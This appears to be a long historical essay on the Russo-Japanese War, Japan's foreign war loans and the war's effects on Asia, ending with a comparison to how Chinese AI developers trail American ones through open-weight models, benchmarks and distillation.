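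Japanese gunners concentrated their fire on the leading Russian ships. The battleship *Oslyabya* sank about an hour after the shooting began, and Rozhestvensky's flagship caught fire and left the line. By sunset four Russian battleships had sunk. Japanese destroyers and torpedo boats attacked through the night, and two more battleships went down by morning. Rear Admiral Nikolai Nebogatov, who had taken over from the wounded Rozhestvensky, surrendered most of the remaining ships on 28 May. One cruiser and two destroyers from the Russian fleet of 38 ships reached Vladivostok. Japan lost three torpedo boats.

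According to the witness, the Japanese shot badly on 10 August 1904 and then trained hard. The article estimates that they fired 1,275 12-inch shells at Tsushima and that 19.6 percent of them hit, or about 250. Nobody on a Russian ship could have counted the Japanese shells, so the percentage is too precise and may be far too high. The shooting's effect is less doubtful, since Russia's new battleships were out of action within hours.

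### Why Russia lost

Japan could fight on equal terms because the war was so far from European Russia. For the first months, Russia had to rely on the soldiers and ships already in East Asia. The Baltic Fleet's long voyage also exhausted its crews and fouled its hulls. But distance doesn't explain Japan's later victories on land. By the battles of Liaoyang and Mukden, the railway had brought Kuropatkin enough troops to outnumber the Japanese, and he lost both.

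Japan had prepared specifically for a war with Russia and chose when to start it. Hammac, an American officer writing at the US Army's staff college, argues that Japan defeated a stronger enemy through its skill in linking battles into a campaign. The landings in Korea, the isolation of Port Arthur and Nogi's march to Mukden fit this view. Hammac also says Russia had superior land and naval forces, which is true of its total strength but not of its forces in Manchuria in the spring of 1904. The Japanese did not always fight skilfully. In his first assault on Port Arthur, for example, Nogi sent infantry against machine guns and concrete fortifications.

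Russian commanders lost battles they had enough men to win, or at least to draw. Kuropatkin repeatedly ordered a retreat while much of his line was intact. He may have had sound reasons, since he was getting more soldiers every month, but the retreats wore down his army's confidence. Clarke, in *Trafalgar of the East*, blames the navy's failure on a class system that promoted nobles over more talented men. Admiral Stepan Makarov, the navy's most respected commander, was an exception, because his father had risen from the lower ranks. A mine killed him off Port Arthur in April 1904, and nobody of similar ability replaced him.

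Unrest in Russia helps explain the peace more than the defeats do. On 22 January 1905 soldiers in St Petersburg fired on unarmed demonstrators, and strikes and revolts spread across the empire. Port Arthur had already surrendered. According to Kawai, Tsar Nicholas II still wanted to fight after Mukden and was ready to talk only after Russia lost its fleet at Tsushima. Without the fleet, Russia could no longer cut off the Japanese army by sea. To win, it would have had to push that army back by land while facing a revolution at home.

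### How close Japan came to exhaustion

Japan sent more than a million soldiers to the mainland. Besides the dead, more than 150,000 were wounded, and experienced officers were hard to replace. After Mukden, Yamagata Aritomo, the chief of the general staff, warned the cabinet that Russia still had strong forces at home while Japan had used up its own. By the summer the railway ran without a break, and the Russian army in Manchuria had grown larger again.

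The army ran short of shells almost from the start because it had based its stocks on its experience in the war with China. In one day at Nanshan, near Port Arthur, in May 1904, its guns reportedly fired about as many shells as they had in that whole war. The arsenals could not keep up, so Japan ordered more shells from Europe, which used up foreign currency.

Japan's most urgent problem in 1904 was finding money for foreign payments, and Gary Dean Best's *Financial Diplomacy* gives the figures. The Bank of Japan's gold and silver fell from 117 million yen at the end of 1903 to 67 million by the end of May 1904. The government expected the war to cost 450 million yen, including 150 million in foreign payments, since it had spent about a third of the cost of its war with China abroad. The Bank's vice-governor, Takahashi Korekiyo, had predicted that the reserve would fall to 52 million. Japan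 was therefore about 100 million yen (£10 million) short before the fighting began. This estimate covered only a campaign to drive Russia out of Korea.

Without lenders, Japan would have had to buy less abroad or give up the gold standard, and either would have made it harder to get the shells and equipment it needed from Europe. Sergei Witte, the former Russian finance minister, was counting on this. He predicted Japan could afford to fight for at most two and a half years, and Russia for four.

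### Takahashi's mission

Takahashi was an unusual senior official, the illegitimate son of an artist and a fifteen-year-old maid. He began learning English from American missionaries at ten, and according to Smethurst's *Takahashi Korekiyo, the Rothschilds and the Russo-Japanese War, 1904–1907*, his English was the key to his career. In February 1904 the government sent him abroad to raise £10 million, with instructions to tell bankers that the loan would protect the gold reserve and that Japan could pay for the war itself.

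Britain had already refused to guarantee Japanese bonds. Bankers in New York and London were sympathetic, but the United States was still importing capital itself, and the London bankers would not lend. Russian bonds were rising and Japanese ones falling, France was backing Russia's credit, and most people expected Russia to win. Some bankers also thought Britain should not pay for an Asian country's war against a European one.

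On 10 April three British firms finally offered a short-term loan of £3 million at 6 percent. They wanted to appoint someone to supervise Japan's customs, as Sir Robert Hart already did in China. Takahashi refused, pointing out that Japan had never defaulted on a foreign debt. The bankers dropped the demand, and over the next ten days news of Japanese successes pushed up the price of Japan's existing bonds. By 27 April the bankers had agreed to a £10 million loan, but would sell only half of it at once.

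### Jacob Schiff and the first loan

At a dinner to celebrate the agreement, Takahashi sat next to Jacob Schiff, the head of the New York bank Kuhn, Loeb. Schiff, a German-born Jew, had long opposed lending to Russia because of its persecution of Jews. He asked about Japan's economy and plans, and the next day offered to sell the other £5 million in the United States. His offer made London's bankers more willing, since Britain would no longer be supporting Japan alone.

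This account comes mainly from Takahashi's autobiography, in which he credits good luck. Suzuki (1991), in *Foreign Government Loan Issues on the London Capital Market, 1870–1913*, gives more credit to the bankers' international networks and warns that Takahashi could not know what the bankers had discussed among themselves. Smethurst agrees that two London financiers, Lord Revelstoke and Sir Ernest Cassel, brought in Schiff's firm. The dinner may therefore have been less of an accident than Takahashi believed.

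The Rothschilds stayed out of the wartime loans for a reason similar to Schiff's. They feared that the Russian government would take revenge on its Jewish subjects if they lent to Japan openly, and they joined the lending only after the peace.

In London, more than 30,000 people and firms applied for about £150 million of bonds, thirty times the amount on sale there. This figure exaggerates the demand, because many buyers ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction. Even so, the response showed that the bankers had been too cautious.

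### The four loans

| | May 1904 | November 1904 | March 1905 | July 1905 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest military news | Victory at the Yalu | Port Arthur still holding out | Victory at Mukden | Victory at Tsushima |
| Amount | £10 million | £12 million | £30 million | £30 million |
| Interest rate | 6% | 6% | 4½% | 4½% |
| Issue price per £100 | £93½ | £90½ | £90 | £90 |
| Japan received per £100 | £90 | £86½ | £86¼ | About the same |
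| Repayment due within | 7 years | 7 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Security | Customs duties | Customs duties, after the first loan | Tobacco monopoly | Tobacco monopoly, after the third loan |
| Sold in | London, New York | London, New York | London, New York | London, New York, Germany |

The interest rate alone understates what the loans cost, because Japan received less than it had to repay. The true yearly cost is the rate *r* at which the future payments are worth exactly what Japan received. For each £100 of the first loan:

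90 = 6/(1 + *r*) + 6/(1 + *r*)² + … + 106/(1 + *r*)⁷

By this calculation, the first loan cost Japan about 7.9 percent a year, the second about 8.7 percent and the third about 5.7 percent. Japan's borrowing cost fell by a third between the second loan in November 1904 and the third in March 1905, although the third was more than twice as large and ran almost three times as long.

The second loan cost Japan more than the first despite the victory at Liaoyang. Lenders had only a second claim on the customs duties, and the Dogger Bank incident had unsettled the market. The government also made the mistake of delaying. In October Takahashi had an offer of £87½ per £100, but ministers told him to prolong the talks because they expected Port Arthur to be captured soon. Port Arthur held out, the market weakened, and Japan had to accept £86½, which meant £120,000 less on the £12 million loan.

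Japan's victories at Port Arthur and Mukden then changed lenders' minds about who would win. In *Expenditures of the Russo-Japanese war*, Ogawa Gotarō distinguishes the 1904 loans, which Japan sold while the result was in doubt, from those of 1905, when victory seemed almost certain. He notes that Japan had to pledge security even for the later loans because its international standing was still low.

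The government asked for the fourth loan within weeks of Tsushima. London's bankers objected that investors were still paying for the third and that Japan already had large deposits there. Some newspapers suspected that Japan was preparing to continue the war. Takahashi replied that he wanted to borrow before the peace talks, in case they failed. Schiff told him that if London refused, New York and Berlin could sell the whole loan. Schiff brought in German firms through his relatives the Warburgs, bankers in Hamburg, although Germany had joined Russia and France ten years earlier in making Japan return Liaodong. London's bankers then agreed to the loan.

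### The share of foreign loans

The government sold short-term war bonds at home five times between March 1904 and May 1905. Officials presented buying them as a patriotic duty and offered them in amounts ordinary people could afford. The first issue, for 100 million yen, attracted more than 1.3 million subscriptions. But Japan had little capital of its own, so interest rates were high. The minimum price of the bonds fell from 95 to 90 yen per 100 yen of face value, while the price of foreign loans stopped falling in 1905.

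Ogawa calculates that foreign loans made up more than half of all war loans. Other historians give different shares. Best says roughly half, and Kawai two thirds. Most of the disagreement comes from what they count:

| What is counted | Foreign | Domestic | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value of all war loans | 800 million yen | 783 million yen | 51% |
| Money the treasury received | 690 million yen | 729 million yen | 49% |
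| Face value, only loans sold before the peace | 800 million yen | 480 million yen | 63% |

The last row leaves out the domestic loans that the government sold in 1906 to meet costs left over from the war, so it is the best measure of how far Japan depended on foreign lenders while it was fighting. Its figure is close to Kawai's two thirds. The ordinary budget supplied only about 182 million of the war fund's 1,721 million yen, mainly through tax increases.

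The total cost is also uncertain. Kawai gives 1.7 billion yen and Best almost 2 billion, nearly eight times the cost of the war with China. Best concludes that Japan could hardly have ended the war successfully without the foreign loans. The loans also supported the currency and left more money in the country for people to buy domestic bonds, so they were probably more important than their share of the funding suggests. Even with them, Japan could not fight for as long as Russia could. By June 1905 the government had already spent 200 million yen more than it had planned for the year, and domestic bonds were a heavy burden on the public.

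Russia's credit, by contrast, weakened. Witte, who negotiated the peace, later wrote that by the time of the talks his country had "exhausted all our means and had lost our credit abroad". He had a reason to make continuing the war look hopeless, but investors did turn away from Russian bonds during the war, and Russia raised a very large loan in Paris only in 1906, after the peace.

### The Treaty of Portsmouth

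Soon after Tsushima the Japanese government asked the American president, Theodore Roosevelt, to arrange peace talks. Witte and Japan's foreign minister, Komura Jutarō, met in August 1905 at Portsmouth, on the American east coast. They agreed quickly on Korea and Port Arthur, but not on the island of Sakhalin or on Japan's demand that Russia pay the cost of the war. The tsar refused to pay anything, and his army in Manchuria was growing. Japan's leaders decided they could not afford to keep fighting for an indemnity.

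Under the treaty, signed on 5 September 1905, Russia recognized Japan's dominant position in Korea. It gave Japan its lease on Port Arthur and the nearby port of Dalian, the southern branch of its Manchurian railway, and the southern half of Sakhalin. Both sides agreed to withdraw their troops from the rest of Manchuria.

*Military victory, psychological shock and the imagination*, an essay for a course at the U.S. Naval War College, argues that the terms were generous and that Japan could hardly have got better ones. This seems right, since Russia gave up territory even though no Japanese soldier had come near its main cities. But the treaty left Japan with all its debts. Interest on the four foreign loans alone came to about £4 million, or 40 million yen, a year. In November 1905 Takahashi sold another £25 million of bonds, at 4 percent, to replace expensive domestic ones. In 1907, with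 the Rothschilds' help, he replaced the 6 percent loans of 1904 with a 5 percent loan that needed no security. Investors paid £99½ for every £100 of the new loan.

Most Japanese did not know how weak their army had become. They had paid rising taxes for ten years and lost almost 90,000 men. They also remembered that China had paid a large indemnity in 1895 after a much smaller war. On the day of the signing, a crowd gathered in Hibiya Park in Tokyo to oppose the treaty. Rioters attacked the home minister's residence, a pro-government newspaper and police boxes across the city. The government declared martial law, and at least 17 people died. Protests spread to other cities, and the prime minister, Katsura Tarō, resigned in January 1906.

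## What the victory changed in Asia and Europe

While crowds in Tokyo rioted against the 1905 peace, people elsewhere in Asia and in Egypt celebrated Japan's victory. According to *Meaning of the Battle of the Sea of Japan*, a text by the museum aboard the battleship *Mikasa*, the victory gave Asia hope and greatly strengthened the drive for independence among peoples under foreign rule. A common version of this claim is that the victory ended European invulnerability in Asia.

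Within months, the Russo-Japanese War had badly damaged the belief that Europeans could not be beaten. It shifted the military balance in north-eastern Asia but hardly anywhere else, and most European colonies in Asia lasted at least another four decades.

### What contemporaries wrote

Jawaharlal Nehru, later independent India's first prime minister, was fourteen when the war began. In *An Autobiography* (1936) he recalls waiting for the newspapers every day and buying many books about Japan. He found the history confusing but liked the tales of knights, and he dreamed of fighting for India "sword in hand". In May 1905 he read about Japan's victory at Tsushima on the train from Dover to London, on his way to boarding school, and arrived "in high good humour". The war strengthened a sympathy he already had. A few years earlier he had sided with the Boers, white settlers in South Africa who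 were fighting Britain.

The Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen was in Europe when news of Tsushima arrived. In a speech at Kobe in November 1924, translated as *Sun Yat-sen's speech on Pan-Asianism* (1941), he said that the news painfully surprised most British people, although Britain was Japan's ally. When he sailed home through the Suez Canal, smiling Egyptians asked him whether he was Japanese and whether the news was true. "We regarded the Japanese victory as our own victory," he said.

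Sun had reason to please that audience. According to *Envisaging East Asia* (2021), a study of how Korean newspapers covered the speech, he may have gone to Japan partly to seek political and financial support. His writing during the war was less enthusiastic. *The True Solution of the Chinese Question* (1904) opens with his prediction that China would become the main field of struggle between countries "striving for the mastery in Asia". Twenty years later, he may have remembered feeling more Asian solidarity than he had at the time.

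Reformers in Persia and the Ottoman Empire used the war against their own rulers. *World War Zero?* (Krebs, 2012), a survey of research published around the war's centenary, reports that Persian revolutionaries saw the war as a victory of constitutional government over autocracy. Russia had long supported the shah, but was now occupied with war and revolution. In August 1906 the shah agreed to a parliament, but gave only a small minority the vote. Russia's weakness probably helped the Persians at least as much as Japan's example did.

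The Ottoman sultan was glad to see his old enemy beaten but feared that revolution would spread, and his government censored news of the war. The Young Turks, who opposed him partly from exile, praised "progressive" Japan to attack him. In 1908 they forced him to restore the constitution he had suspended thirty years earlier. Pertev Demirhan, an Ottoman colonel who served as an observer on General Nogi's staff, had come home predicting that his empire would soon rise as brilliantly as Japan. In Vietnam, Phan Bội Châu, a leader of the opposition to French rule, thought the victory had helped awaken his people.

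Many admirers attributed Japan's victory to the reforms they already wanted. Constitutionalists in Persia and China credited its constitution, and the Young Turks credited its combination of old moral values with Western science. Some Muslims hoped that the emperor would convert to Islam and become caliph. Fewer admirers seem to have noticed the role of the land tax or the London bankers. Even in 1924, Sun said that Japan had created its army and navy "independent of European aid or assistance", although British yards had built all six of the battleships it had in 1904.

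European writers often cared more about what the war revealed about Russia. The novelist Joseph Conrad, a Pole born under Russian rule, argued in his essay *Autocracy and War* (*The Fortnightly Review*, 1905) that the Japanese armies had ended the fear of Russian power. He expected no Russian war of revenge in East or Central Asia. Lenin, in exile, welcomed the fall of Port Arthur as a triumph of progressive Asia over reactionary Europe.

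The German general Colmar von der Goltz, who had helped modernize the Ottoman army, received long letters from Pertev at the front. Goltz concluded that fighting spirit could let a weaker nation defeat a stronger one. This lesson was risky because Japan had also relied on Russia's distance from the fighting and on a fleet equal to the one it faced.

Other Westerners were frightened. The American novelist Jack London reported on the war for the Hearst newspapers, and when he saw Russian prisoners he felt solidarity with them as fellow whites. In a 1910 story he imagined the West attacking a modernized China with biological weapons. Krebs also cites Daniel Métraux, who instead sees London as a critic of Western racism. Still, Japan's victory strengthened talk of a "yellow peril", the idea that Asians threatened white nations, and contributed to American restrictions on Japanese immigration.

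### Ethiopia's victory in 1896

Sun called Russia's defeat the first by an Asian country over a European power in several hundred years. An African country had already defeated a European army on 1 March 1896, when the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II destroyed an Italian army of fewer than 20,000 men at Adwa with a force several times as large. Italy then recognized Ethiopia's independence. Krebs complains that most of the centenary literature on Japan ignores Adwa. He thinks it affected colonized peoples in the same way and that historians should treat the two victories as a double impetus.

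Europeans at the time found Ethiopia's victory over Italy at Adwa easier to dismiss than Japan's victory over Russia. Italy was the weakest of the great powers, and its army had been heavily outnumbered. Other Europeans, including Russians, mocked the Italians. Zulus and Afghans had also beaten British forces in single battles, but the British had come back with more men.

Russia's defeat was harder to dismiss than Italy's at Adwa. Russia had the largest army in Europe and brought in reinforcements for more than a year, yet it lost at Mukden with the larger force. Its defeat at sea had even less precedent. European powers had reached Japan and much of Asia by sea, and local rulers rarely had anything to match a modern warship. At Tsushima an Asian navy destroyed a European fleet that had battleships, wireless and rangefinders of the same general kind as its own. Adwa could not have shown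 that an African or Asian state might control its own seas, because Ethiopia had no navy.

### European strength after 1905

Japan was now the strongest naval power in East Asian waters. Britain accepted this because it wanted its ships nearer home, where Germany was building a large fleet. In August 1905 the two countries renewed their alliance and extended it to India, which Britain thought Russia might threaten next. Japan promised to help defend British India while Indians were celebrating Japan's victory as a step towards their own freedom.

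Russia had lost to Japan, but it was still far stronger than Persia. In 1907 Russia and Britain divided Persia into spheres of influence without consulting it. In 1908 the shah's Cossack Brigade, commanded by a Russian colonel, shelled the parliament building. In 1911 Russia sent troops into northern Persia, and under this pressure the Persian government closed the parliament.

The European empires also kept their colonies for decades. Britain left India in 1947, the Netherlands gave up Indonesia in 1949 after a war, and France gave up Vietnam in 1954 after a longer one. The United States ruled the Philippines until 1946. In his speech, Sun credited the victory of 1905 with starting independence movements in Egypt, Persia, Turkey, Afghanistan and India, some of which he said had already succeeded. But those successes owed at least as much to the First World War, which destroyed the Ottoman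 and Russian empires and left Britain short of money and troops.

Historians disagree about how much the example of 1905 mattered in the long run. According to Krebs's survey, most think it strengthened nationalism across South-East Asia. Gesa Westermann denies that it was decisive there and gives more weight to Marxism, the Indian National Congress and Woodrow Wilson's call for self-determination. Krebs adds that the war set off no spontaneous uprisings in the colonies, and that admirers such as Nehru and Sukarno, later Indonesia's first president, did not turn their sympathy for Japan into political action. Their inaction proves little, since Nehru was fifteen in 1905 and Sukarno was a small child.

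Several of the movements were older than the war, which is a better reason for caution. Indians had founded their National Congress in 1885, and Filipinos had risen against Spain in 1896. The large Indian protests of 1905 began after Britain divided Bengal. Japan's victory probably made existing nationalists more confident and helped them recruit, as Nehru's memories suggest, but it gave them no weapons or money.

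### Why few countries could repeat Japan's programme

Krebs follows the historian Cemil Aydin in arguing that the war changed how Asian intellectuals explained their countries' poverty. They came to see it as a temporary delay that reforms like Japan's could make up in a few decades. But those reforms required a government that controlled its own taxes and could buy ships from any country it chose, and colonies had no such government.

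Many independent states did not fully control their revenue either. From 1881, European creditors collected several of the Ottoman Empire's taxes through their own administration. Persia had pledged customs revenue to repay Russian loans, and Belgian officials ran its customs service. Japan refused such an arrangement in 1904 and still got its loan.

Ethiopia had defeated Italy once but could not keep what it had won. Reformers there, the "Japanizers" Krebs mentions, wanted to follow Japan's path, and the constitution of 1931 drew on the Meiji one. But Italy still held the coast, and Ethiopia had very little industry and limited revenue. In 1935 Italy invaded again, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital the next year.

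### The protectorate over Korea

Japan had told the world that it was fighting for Korea's independence. Korea declared itself neutral, but Japanese troops landed there at once. In February 1904 the Korean government had to sign an alliance with Japan, and no foreign power protested.

Japan then secured foreign acceptance of its position in Korea. In July 1905 Prime Minister Katsura assured the American secretary of war, William Howard Taft, that Japan had no designs on the Philippines, and Taft accepted Japanese control of Korea. Britain recognized Japan's dominance there when it renewed their alliance, and Russia did the same in the Treaty of Portsmouth.

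In November 1905 Itō Hirobumi went to Seoul and, with Japanese soldiers around the palace, pressed Korean ministers into signing a treaty that made Korea a Japanese protectorate. Korea kept its own ruler, but Japan controlled its foreign relations. The United States closed its legation soon afterwards. Emperor Gojong appealed to an international conference at The Hague in 1907, but the conference would not seat his envoys. Japan then forced him to abdicate and disbanded the Korean army, and many of the soldiers joined a guerrilla war that Japan took several years to suppress.

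In 1909 a Korean nationalist, An Jung-geun, shot Itō dead at Harbin in Manchuria. An said at his trial that Koreans had welcomed Japan's victory over Russia because Japan had promised to protect their independence. Japan annexed Korea in August 1910.

Krebs reports an argument by the historian H. Seok about why Japan waited five years after the war to annex Korea. Japan remembered how three powers had made it give up Liaodong in 1895 and did not want to provoke them again. Secret agreements with Russia in 1907 and 1910 divided Manchuria into spheres of interest, and Japan felt free to annex Korea only after the second. If this is right, Japan still needed Russia's consent even after defeating it.

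### Disappointed admirers

Japan's treatment of Korea conflicted with its image as a liberator. Egyptian nationalists had taken Japan's victory as a sign that the British could be made to leave, but in 1910 Ōkuma Shigenobu, a former Japanese prime minister, named British rule in Egypt as a model for Japanese rule in Korea.

Japan also helped other empires keep order. It recognized French rule in Indochina and, under pressure from Paris, expelled Vietnamese students whom Phan Bội Châu had encouraged to come. Phan had to leave Japan in 1909. Filipino nationalists lost interest in Japan once it accepted American rule of the Philippines.

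China suffered directly because much of the war took place on its territory, though its government had declared itself neutral. China asked to attend the peace conference, but Japan, Russia and Theodore Roosevelt all refused. Japan then took over Russia's lease and railway in southern Manchuria. Many Chinese, including the future ruler Chiang Kai-shek, still admired Japan enough to study there, but enthusiasm turned to resentment as Japanese demands grew.

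At the end of his Kobe speech, Sun asked the Japanese whether they would serve the Western "rule of Might" or defend the Eastern "rule of Right". *Envisaging East Asia* recounts that in Korea, the nationalist *Dong-A Ilbo* used Sun's words to encourage resistance to Japan, while the colonial government's *Mai-Il Shinpo* used them to argue for an Asia led by Japan.

Pan-Asian solidarity was irrelevant to Japan's foreign policy in the 1920s, but the government officially endorsed the idea in the 1930s (Aydin, 2008, *Japan's Pan-Asianism and the Legitimacy of Imperial World Order, 1931-1945*). Roger Brown, in *Visions of a Virtuous Manifest Destiny*, describes how Japan used Sun Yat-sen's Confucian terms to defend its conquests. Nehru, who had cheered for Japan as a boy, condemned its war in China. In 1942 Japanese armies drove the British, Dutch and Americans out of much of South-East Asia,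 which damaged colonial rule far more than Tsushima had, but the people they claimed to liberate soon found themselves worse off.

### The end of the unequal treaties

Sun dated Asia's recovery from the day Japan freed itself from the unequal treaties. That happened in two stages, the first before the war with Russia. In July 1894 Britain signed a treaty that would end extraterritoriality, the privilege of having British consuls try British subjects in Japan. The other powers followed, and the change took effect in the summer of 1899. In return, Japan let foreigners live and trade outside the old treaty ports.

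Britain signed the treaty about two weeks before Japan declared war on China, so Japan's victories over China and Russia can't explain the concession. Years of legal reform can explain more of it, and Japan promised to have its new law codes in force before the treaty took effect.

The treaties of the 1890s raised some import duties but limited others for twelve years. When they expired in 1911, Japan negotiated new ones that gave it full control of its tariffs. The victory over Russia may have made these talks easier, but the older treaties had already set the date they would expire.

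Japan was willing to hold such privileges itself. It sent warships to Korea in 1875 and obtained consular courts there the next year, much as Western powers had in Japan. It gained the same right in China in 1896, three years before foreigners in Japan lost theirs. After 1905 it got Western consular courts in Korea abolished, which strengthened its own hold on the country.

### Japan as a great power

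Since the Congress of Vienna in 1815, "great power" had meant one of the few states that the others consulted on important questions. In 1900 these were Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy, and the United States was joining them. No treaty defined the term. The German historian Leopold von Ranke had proposed in 1833 that a great power must be able to hold its own against all the others, even if they united, but few states could have passed that test. In practice, governments looked at several signs:

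| Sign of a great power | When Japan had it |
|---|---|
| Colonies overseas | 1895, with Taiwan |
| Its own courts for foreigners on its soil | 1899 |
| An alliance with a great power on equal terms | 1902 |
| Victory over a great power | 1905 |
| Ambassadors from the other powers, instead of lower-ranking ministers | From 1905 |
| Full control of its own tariffs | 1911 |
| A place among the leading powers at a general peace conference | 1919 |

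Soon after the war ended in 1905, the great powers all raised their legations in Tokyo to embassies. They usually sent ambassadors only to each other and kept legations elsewhere, so by diplomatic custom the change clearly marked Japan as a great power.

The historian Rotem Kowner, whom Krebs cites, disagrees. He says Japan was still a regional power in 1906, and dates its rise to the First World War, when the European powers had to reduce their role in East Asia and China was falling apart. His view fits Japan's resources better. Japan had borrowed much of its war money abroad, was still far poorer than Britain, and could not have fought a second war against Russia soon after the first. In 1905 it could defeat one great power near its own coast, while Britain could send a fleet to almost any sea.

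Western powers gave Japan diplomatic equality but still did not see the Japanese as equals. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan sat with Britain, France, Italy and the United States as one of the five leading powers. It proposed that the covenant of the new League of Nations recognize racial equality, but Western powers blocked the proposal.

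## How followers in AI obtain what leaders know and own

Meiji Japan learned from foreign books and from foreigners it hired, bought its battleships in Europe, and borrowed much of the money for its war with Russia. A company that trails in AI can similarly read published research, download other companies' models, hire experienced researchers, buy or rent chips, and raise money from investors. The leaders are American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They make most of the frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. The best-known followers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

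### How far behind the followers are

In 1872 Ōkubo Toshimichi thought Japan was fifty years behind Britain. Most estimates put the lag in AI at three to nine months. They usually compare closed models, which a company keeps private and sells access to, with open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes. Weights are the billions of numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run and adapt the model. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag is a fair estimate of China's, although some Chinese companies keep models closed.

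The programmer who writes as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates the lag like this:

lag = release date of the follower's model − date when a leader's model first scored at least as high

In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long the follower will need to reach 60.

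Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group's running list of its own measurements, puts the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Both figures are based on the group's index of general ability. In May the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the same scores could support a longer lag. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from Moonshot, scores 152 with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap.

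The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured only skill at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI then had each model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not itself been at the frontier, so the 4-to-7-month range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag.

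The simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models. A more important limit is that the open models matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

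Later estimates of the lag are mostly longer. In September 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and in October it put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and put it eight months behind, though nearly level in mathematics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap instead of a widening one. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

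The highest figure, nine months, is a forecast of what could happen if China loses access to chips and to the leaders' outputs. It comes from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which Tom's Hardware published in late November 2026. The same article reports that the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

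Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence reached almost the opposite conclusion a month earlier. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, they compared scores on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and Anthropic's model got 83.4. A gap of a few points on one test is hard to convert into months of lag, and good models tend to get similar scores on a test that most of them do well on.

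Public tests may also favour followers, because developers can train their models on similar questions. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

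Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to nine months. The shorter estimates come from public tests of general ability. These comparisons use release dates, so they miss any stronger models that leaders use internally. They also leave out price. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For many buyers, a cheap model that is half a year behind may be good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from.

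### Papers and downloadable models

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Anyone could copy it, much as Japanese engineers could buy the standard British manuals. Since then the leaders have published less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method. Companies became more secretive to avoid helping their competitors, not because a government ordered it.

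An open-weight model, unlike a paper, is a finished product that anyone can copy for almost nothing, but followers can learn little from its weights about how its makers trained it. A company can download one and adapt it to a new task without paying for the original training. American firms do this too. According to The Decoder, the software company Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight model.

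The developer alone decides whether to publish a model's weights, and cannot take them back once they are published. As AISI points out, people can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. By late 2026 no rule had stopped developers from publishing weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the voluntary White House scheme for reviewing frontier models reportedly covers only closed ones.

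Some developers have begun to withhold their models' weights. Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Alibaba, long one of the most open developers, has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private. Followers that build on other companies' models therefore depend on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish weights.

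### Distillation

Followers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Leaders routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Japan's nearest equivalent was perhaps the spinning-company school that taught from a British machine maker's instructions, though in distillation the teaching material comes from the model itself.

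A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To distil a stronger model, a follower would typically:

1. collect or write many questions in the area it wants to improve, such as fixing faulty programs;
2. send them to the stronger model and save the answers, with the written reasoning where it is visible;
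3. throw out bad answers, for instance by running each program to see if it works;
4. adjust its own model's weights so that the saved answers become more probable;
5. test the result and write new questions where the model is still weak.

In the fourth step, the follower tries to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

*N* is the number of tokens in a saved answer, and each *p* is the probability the follower's model gave to the token the stronger model produced. If the follower's model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is about 1.54. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.23, and the follower's model will usually write the same answer.

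A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities of all the tokens the model did not choose. An outsider normally sees only the finished text. The outsider can partly make up for this by having the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers, then training the weaker one to give answers that get better grades.

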